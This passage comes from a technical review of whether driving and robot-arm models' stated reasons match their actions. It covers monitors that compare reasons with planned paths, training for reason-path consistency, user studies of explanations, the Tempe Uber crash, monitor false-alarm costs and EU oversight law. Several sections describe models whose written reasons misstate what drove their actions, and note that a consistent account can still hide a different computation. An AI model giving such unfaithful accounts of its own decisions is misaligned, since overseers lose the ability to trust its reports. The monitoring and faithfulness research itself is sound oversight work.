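Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited reasons with unedited paths. For every scene in which the stated reason committed the car to going left or right, they checked which side the path ended on.

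| Model and scenes | Ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

Both Alpamayo models did about as well as a coin toss. AutoVLA did far better, although the edits had shown that its path depends little on the content of its text. This is probably because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could lead it both to give a reason for turning left and to plan a path to the left.

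The figures for Alpamayo are probably too low. A language model labelled the stated directions, so some labels may be wrong. A larger problem is that the team judged each path by its sideways endpoint, which can mislead on a bend. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason was to nudge left around a rubbish bin. The car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But the road curved right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading and appeared to contradict the reason. The Alpamayo-1.5 examples are small nudges. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths ended about seven metres apart at the median, so many were probably full turns, for which the endpoint works well.

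Yu and colleagues collected 150 reasons and paths from Alpamayo-1.5 in a simulator built from recordings of real drives. People first judged the reasons without seeing the paths. They rejected 50, mostly because the images didn't support them, as when a vehicle described as ahead was in the next lane. For 74 of the remaining 100, the path matched the stated manoeuvre. This is well above 46%, but the sample also includes easier cases, such as staying in lane.

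Yu and colleagues also proposed making this comparison while the car drives. Their monitor finds the lane that the planned path follows most closely and calculates how far each point on the path lies from the lane's centre. A language model then receives these distances with the stated reason and scores how well they match. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms. Without the lane information, it caught 18 and raised 15 false alarms.

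Mismatches are worth detecting even if nobody knows their cause, because seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Speed is a problem because the car makes a new plan ten times a second, and the only language-based judge that was nearly fast enough raised 22 false alarms. The monitor also depends on people removing unreliable reasons beforehand. Because it only checks whether the reasons match the driving, it could approve reasons like ORION's, which match even though their meaning doesn't affect the driving.

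### Training for faithfulness

If the reasons models give today aren't faithful, developers may be able to train models to give better ones. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (July 2026), Foutter, Cercola and colleagues proposed a way to do this. They distinguish faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its path, from functional reasoning, which improves the driving whether or not it is faithful. In 200 scenes with Alpamayo, they found that reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

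Their own model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and then plans a path. A second network, the critic, checks five links:

1. The images support the description.
2. The description supports the justification.
3. The justification supports the manoeuvre.
4. The path carries out the manoeuvre.
5. The path fits the justification.

For each link *e*, the critic estimates a probability *c<sub>e</sub>* that the two parts are consistent. Leaving aside a small term for correct formatting, training maximises

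$$-\text{path error} + \sum_{e=1}^{5} \log c_e$$

A link with a probability of 0.9 carries a penalty of about 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.1 carries a penalty of 2.3. The model can therefore greatly reduce its penalty by repairing a clearly broken link, such as a reason to brake followed by a path that speeds up.

On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, all five links held in 61.4% of cases for this model, compared with 57.5% for a model rewarded for reasoning like an expert's and 43.4% for one rewarded only for an accurate path. Its average path error was 4.32 metres, only slightly higher than the 4.17 metres for the model rewarded only for accuracy.

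The team also used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model's reason and path were both appropriate to the hazard in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Reliance on Google's Gemini model also weakens the main result. Gemini labelled the examples used to train the critic and also judged the final consistency scores. Foutter and colleagues found that Gemini agreed with the majority of human judges on 87–95% of examples, depending on the link, but the trained model may still have partly learned to produce what Gemini rates as consistent. They also acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a model can give a perfectly consistent account and still compute its path another way.

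The two versions of Alpamayo offer more direct evidence that training can strengthen the effect of reasons on the path. The newer model, Alpamayo-1.5, was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between reasons and driving, while the tested version of Alpamayo-R1 was not. In the KAIST study, negating the reason had about six times as much effect on the newer model, relative to the effect of blanking the cameras. In Uber's simulator, false reasons had three to five times as much effect on the newer model. But Nguyen and colleagues note that it also has a stronger backbone and more training data, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference.

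### The same standard inside the network

Explanations from inside a network should pass the same test. Patching and steering are better suited to it than a probe alone, because they change the supposed cause. One of the Sokoban probes predicted the agent's next box fairly well, but using it to intervene had almost no influence on that choice.

Internal methods can also seem accurate but fail in use. Wulff and Cangelosi tested a fast approximation to patching that worked for GR00T but not for π0.5. When Grant and colleagues replaced activations in π0.5 with a sparse autoencoder's close reconstruction of them, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Grant and colleagues therefore accept a feature as part of the mechanism only if changing it has the expected effect while the robot runs.

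Even a successful intervention leaves some doubt. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* objects that blurred patches create images the game could never produce, so the network's response to them may mean little. Copying or enlarging internal values raises the same problem, because it may put a network into a state that it never reaches by itself. In that case, the experiment shows what the network can do rather than why it acted as it did. Comparisons with random changes of the same size, as in the Sokoban and robot-arm studies, reduce this doubt but don't remove it.

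### Which explanations pass, and what would settle it

The table compares the explanations on both tests, with the figures for internal methods coming from the earlier Sokoban and π0-FAST experiments.

| Explanation | Does it agree with the action? | Does changing it change the action as expected? |
|---|---|---|
| ORION's reasons | Yes, 74–100% for speed | No, shuffled words work as well |
| AutoVLA's reasons | Yes, about 90% for left and right | Weakly, the presence of text matters more |
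| Alpamayo-1.5's reasons | Often not | Yes for speed, not shown for direction |
| DeepThinkVLA's reasoning | Not measured | Partly, it restores about half the lost success |
| Sokoban probe for box directions | Yes, over 90% | In about half of attempts |
| Sokoban probe for the next box | Fairly well | Almost never |
| "Slow" and "low" units in π0-FAST | Not measured | Yes, but not for "fast" and "high" |

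None of these explanations clearly passes both tests. The Sokoban probe for box directions comes closest, but in a small network playing a game with simple rules. Among written reasons, Alpamayo-1.5's have the strongest evidence of an effect on driving, but they don't reliably predict what the car will do.

A convincing experiment would run all the tests on one model, in the kind of scenes it was trained on. NVIDIA is well placed to do this for Alpamayo. Researchers would change "left" to "right" in the model's stated reason and measure the path against the lane instead of the car's initial heading. They would compare the shift with the one that occurs when the obstacle really is on the other side. They would also separately remove the object named in the reason and an object of similar size that isn't mentioned there. If the reason is faithful, removing the named object should change the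 path much more often than removing the other one.

The same edits would show whether Foutter and colleagues' model has become more faithful or only more consistent. Until a model passes these tests, an engineer investigating a crash should treat the model's written reason as one hypothesis about the cause, and test it by changing the scene and running the model again.

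## Do explanations and alarms help the person in charge?

Suppose a screen in an operator's cabin correctly warns, two seconds before a wheel loader tips its bucket, that the loader has mistaken a parked pickup for the dump truck. An operator watching three other machines may not read the warning in time. One who trusts the loader may assume that it will correct itself, and one who has seen fifty false warnings that week may ignore this one. Even an operator who reads and believes the warning can't do anything useful with it once the gravel is falling.

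Researchers have to test people as well as networks to find out whether an explanation or an alarm helps. They also have to choose what to measure, because someone may feel better informed without being able to predict the policy's next action, or may predict it correctly and still step in too late.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues studied 124 people who had never taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one quarter of the map each turn. The agent received layers of game data rather than camera images.

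The team built the agent to calculate its expected score in six parts, such as points for destroying an enemy fort and points lost for damaging a friendly one:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c=1}^{6} Q_c(s,a)$$

A bar for each part of the expected score shows why the agent prefers one attack to another. If the agent expects 50 points for damage to enemies and −10 for damage to friends from attacking a small fort, and 120 and −30 from attacking a big fort, it attacks the big fort because the total is 90 points rather than 40.

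One group of participants saw these bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a fourth saw only the agent's moves and their results. At each of 14 turns, participants predicted the agent's target before seeing its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. Eight participants noticed that the agent gave too much weight to penalties for harming friendly units, and all eight had seen the bars. But the explanations didn't consistently help people predict the next move, and no group got better at it over the 14 turns. On three turns, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with none predicted best. Some people with both tried to weigh everything they had seen, when the simple guess that the agent would attack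 the weakest enemy was right. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. Everyone had at least eight minutes per turn, whereas an operator on a building site has only seconds.

### Choosing what to show

Showing people the right moments of an agent's behavior may help them more than annotating those moments. In a 2021 study by Huber, Weitz and colleagues, *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, 133 people recruited online watched short films of three Pac-Man agents. The agents played from the screen image, and each had learned from a different scoring rule. Some participants saw moments that a version of Amir and Amir's method had picked as important, and others saw random moments. Half the films of each kind also had saliency maps laid over them.

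Participants then had to choose which of two agents should play on their behalf, with a small payment for choosing the better one.

| Film | Chose the better agent |
|---|---|
| Random moments | 54% |
| Random moments with saliency maps | 65% |
| Important moments | 70% |
| Important moments with saliency maps | 71% |

Without maps, people chose better when they saw important moments instead of random ones, and the difference was statistically significant. Adding maps didn't produce a significant gain, and most people who had maps didn't mention them when they justified their answers. One participant didn't know whether to prefer an agent that looked around the board or one that concentrated on a small area. Satisfaction was also a poor guide to how well people chose in this task, since those who saw the important moments without maps weren't significantly more satisfied with the films than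 those who saw random ones.

Saliency maps are more useful when they highlight something that obviously shouldn't matter. Greydanus and colleagues showed non-experts two Breakout agents, one of which relied on the hint pixels the team had added to the screen. From ordinary video, 68% of viewers thought this agent mainly used the ball. With saliency maps, 68% named the hints, and 58% judged the other agent to have the more robust strategy. Most maps don't highlight anything so obviously irrelevant. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) asked 40 people whether a set of maps belonged to the Pac-Man clip they had just watched. They were right 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

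### A safety driver changes speed

Experiments with games do not settle whether explanations change what people do around a real machine. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) tested this on a closed course. Their car's planner, which works from a list of detected objects rather than camera images, scores several possible paths and picks the one with the best score. The team replaced the planner's last layer with two new ones. The first gives a probability to each of several named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and the second scores the paths from those probabilities alone, so the concepts shown on the display affect the choice of path.

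At one spot the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. The car still stopped there after the team removed the cone, so the display was a better guide to the cause than the driver's guess.

In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate set of written rules had stopped the car each time. The low probability had given the driver a good reason for caution that the car's record of stops would not have given.

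This is a good example of an explanation improving a person's decision, but it involves one experienced driver, with an engineer and a researcher in the car and many repeated runs. The labels were also unreliable. In tests on recorded data, an average of only 23% of the concepts the network reported were correct. The team then showed reconstructions of the events to 120 people online. Those who received the explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first guesses, with an average rating of 3.37 against 5.46. The online study measured what people believed, and no participant had to take over a car.

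### Tempe, 18 March 2018

A supervisor who understands a machine well may still stop watching it. *Deep Learning, Transparency and Trust in Human Robot Teamwork* (Lewis, Li and Sycara, 2020) reviews research showing that operators' trust grows over long periods of success and drops sharply after a failure. It cites an experiment in which people followed a visibly faulty robot through a smoke-filled building instead of the exit signs. People also sometimes trust too little, as did those who ignored mostly correct advice about hotel reviews.

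Uber was testing a self-driving car at night in Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car's software detected objects, predicted their paths and planned in separate stages, so its log contained readable labels. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the log to reconstruct the crash in a 2019 report.

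| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The label switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each switch discards her earlier positions, so the software fails to predict that she will cross. |
| 1.2 | The software identifies a collision risk but holds back for one second. |
| 0.2 | A warning sounds and the car starts to slow. |
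| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel. |

The operator had spent much of the drive looking at a phone and looked up about a second before impact. At 44 miles an hour, or roughly 20 metres a second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 57 metres to stop. That requires nearly three seconds of warning, and the alarm gave a fifth of a second. The safety board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

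Investigators learned from the log which parts of the software to repair, such as the rule that discarded earlier positions. A single network that steered from camera images would have given them far less evidence. But nothing in the log could have helped the operator that night. The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

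### When is an alarm worth acting on?

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. Any monitor involves the same trade-off, and *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) quantifies it for robot arms. Researchers usually score monitors by how well they separate failing runs from successful ones, but *RESCUE* calculates whether acting on the alarms reduces the resources needed to complete the task.

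They used two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated LIBERO tasks. The method works like going back to a saved position in a video game:

1. Run the policy on a task, and save the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps.
2. Go back to a saved point and play on from there four times, with small random disturbances to the arm. Where the result is close, increase this to 16 times.
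3. Do this for each available response. "Continue" lets the policy carry on. "Recover" runs a fixed script that freezes the arm, in some cases lowers it and opens the gripper, then pulls back and returns control to the policy.
4. Count the point as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the success rate is at least 50%. Two successes in four are not enough.

The team did this for 1,562 runs, of which 262 failed, and played out 128,340 continuations. The table shows how many failed runs contained at least one recoverable point. For the last two rows, the team deliberately weakened the policy by disturbing its movements.

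| Policy and tasks | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened further | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, at least one of the two responses could have recovered 34 of the 66 failures. In the other 32, even a perfectly timed alarm would have left no useful option except starting again. Where continuing could still work, the last chance to recover typically came at step 44 of 220. When the robot later dropped an object, that last chance came about 34 steps before the drop, so a person watching for a visible mistake would have been too late. The script helped a lot in the first row but did harm in the last two, where it interrupted policies that might otherwise have succeeded.

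The remaining option is to stop the robot, reset the scene and try again. The team gave a reset a cost of 1 and priced time so that a typical successful run costs 0.1. Stopping then pays only if the share of successful runs with a false alarm stays below

$$f^{*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{1 + c\,(t_{fa} - T_s) + C}$$

The values below are for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, with a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for a while.

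| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of runs that fail | 0.1372 |
| *d* | Share of failures that the monitor catches | 0.879 |
| *c* | Cost of one step | 0.1/97 = 0.00103 |
| *T<sub>f</sub>* | Length of a failed run, in steps | 220 |
| *t<sub>d</sub>* | Average step of the alarm in a failed run | 133 |
| *t<sub>fa</sub>* | Average step of a false alarm | 61.9 |
| *T<sub>s</sub>* | Average length of the wrongly stopped runs, had they continued | 116 |
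| *C* | Cost of completing a task if nobody ever intervenes | 0.2972 |

$$f^{*} = \frac{0.1372}{0.8628}\cdot\frac{0.879 \times 0.00103 \times 87}{1 - 0.0558 + 0.2972} \approx 0.159 \times \frac{0.0788}{1.241} \approx 1.0\%$$

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms therefore made each completed task more expensive than ignoring them, by 0.08 resets.

The limit is so low because a failed run ends in a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the time left in the run, at most 0.23 of the time a reset takes. A false alarm wastes about 1.24 resets' worth of time, and successful runs outnumber failures by six to one. Even a detector that identified every failure at the first step would waste more time than it saved if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs, depending on the policy and on when the false alarms came. The 5% rate that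 engineers commonly aim for is above that range.

None of the monitors was clearly worth using with the two policies at full strength. The team's version of SAFE had a false-alarm target of 5%, but it raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs and added half a reset per task. Having alarms trigger the recovery script instead of a reset cut the waste by a factor of 3 to 13, but the alarms were still not clearly worthwhile. The team's version of SAFE did produce a small saving in one weakened setting, where the policy failed in 34% of runs.

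Standard measures of detection and timing favoured the same monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. One reason to distrust such scores is that every failed run lasted until the time limit, so a program could separate failures from successes perfectly just by counting steps.

These results concern wasted time more than safety, because the calculation assumes that failures never cause damage. Suppose each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm always came early enough to prevent that damage. The same calculation would then allow false alarms in about 10.9% of successful runs, and the simple monitor would be worth using. The acceptable false-alarm rate would be far higher for a loader that might hit someone.

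No human took part in the study. A person with a remote control might rescue some of the 32 runs that the script couldn't, or might understand the scene too late to help. Researchers could test this by placing operators in the saved situations and timing their responses.

### What the law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it properly, and to come with instructions that state their accuracy and limits. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them while they run, and stop them. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency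 to trust the system too much.

Neither article applies yet. A July 2026 amendment set new start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. The amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for changing the rules.

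Articles 13 and 14 will mostly affect robots and cars indirectly. They don't directly apply to cars, which have their own approval rules, and the amendment moved machinery into the same group of products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* require the European Commission to write the high-risk requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation instead, to apply by 2 August 2028. The French workplace safety body EUROGIP notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that how well this works will depend on wording that is still to come. The Machinery Regulation takes effect in January 2027 and already has a rule for autonomous mobile machines such as loaders. Their supervisors must receive an accurate view of the machine's surroundings and a warning of any danger that needs their intervention, and must be able to stop the machine remotely.

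Rules for automated driving make the vehicle responsible for more of this. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping and applies in Europe and Japan, the car must check that the driver is available. When it asks the driver to take over, it must normally keep driving safely for at least ten seconds, then stop if nobody responds. It must also brake for an imminent collision without waiting for the driver. EU rules from 2022 for fully automated vehicles require the system to reach a safe stop by itself. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, once fully in force, will generally protect the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an approved car drives itself, and make a company answerable instead. US regulators have relied mainly on crash reports and state permits.

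### Duties compared with abilities

| What the person is supposed to do | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits | Anderson and colleagues' bars and maps together improved descriptions. Selected films helped people choose the better agent. |
| Interpret its output correctly | Kenny and colleagues' display corrected mistaken beliefs. Anderson and colleagues found no consistent gain in predicting the next action. |
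| Stay aware of trusting it too much | People followed a faulty robot, and the Tempe operator stopped watching. |
| Step in or stop the machine | None of these user studies measured it under time pressure. In RESCUE, about half of one policy's failures left no useful response but a reset. |

The duty to stay aware of automation bias has the weakest support. An operator can know that people trust machines too much and still look away after an hour of faultless driving. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on the companies that supply AI systems and gives too little weight to design and working conditions as causes of the bias. The Tempe crash supports this argument, since Uber had left an operator alone at night with a car that rarely needed help. Training may not make up for poor working conditions, and the 2026 amendment relaxed the duty to train. According to FPF,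 companies must now support their staff's knowledge of AI but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The ten-second rule fits the evidence better because it doesn't depend on a person reacting instantly. The Simplex switch similarly brakes the loader while it still has room to stop. The operator can then take a minute to read the display and decide what to do, and a false alarm causes a short delay.

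A certifier could also test supervisors directly by showing them recorded scenes at unexpected moments during a normal shift and timing their decisions. An operator who chooses correctly in nine scenes out of ten but takes eight seconds to decide can supervise a loader that stops and waits for an answer, but shouldn't be the only safeguard on one that keeps moving.
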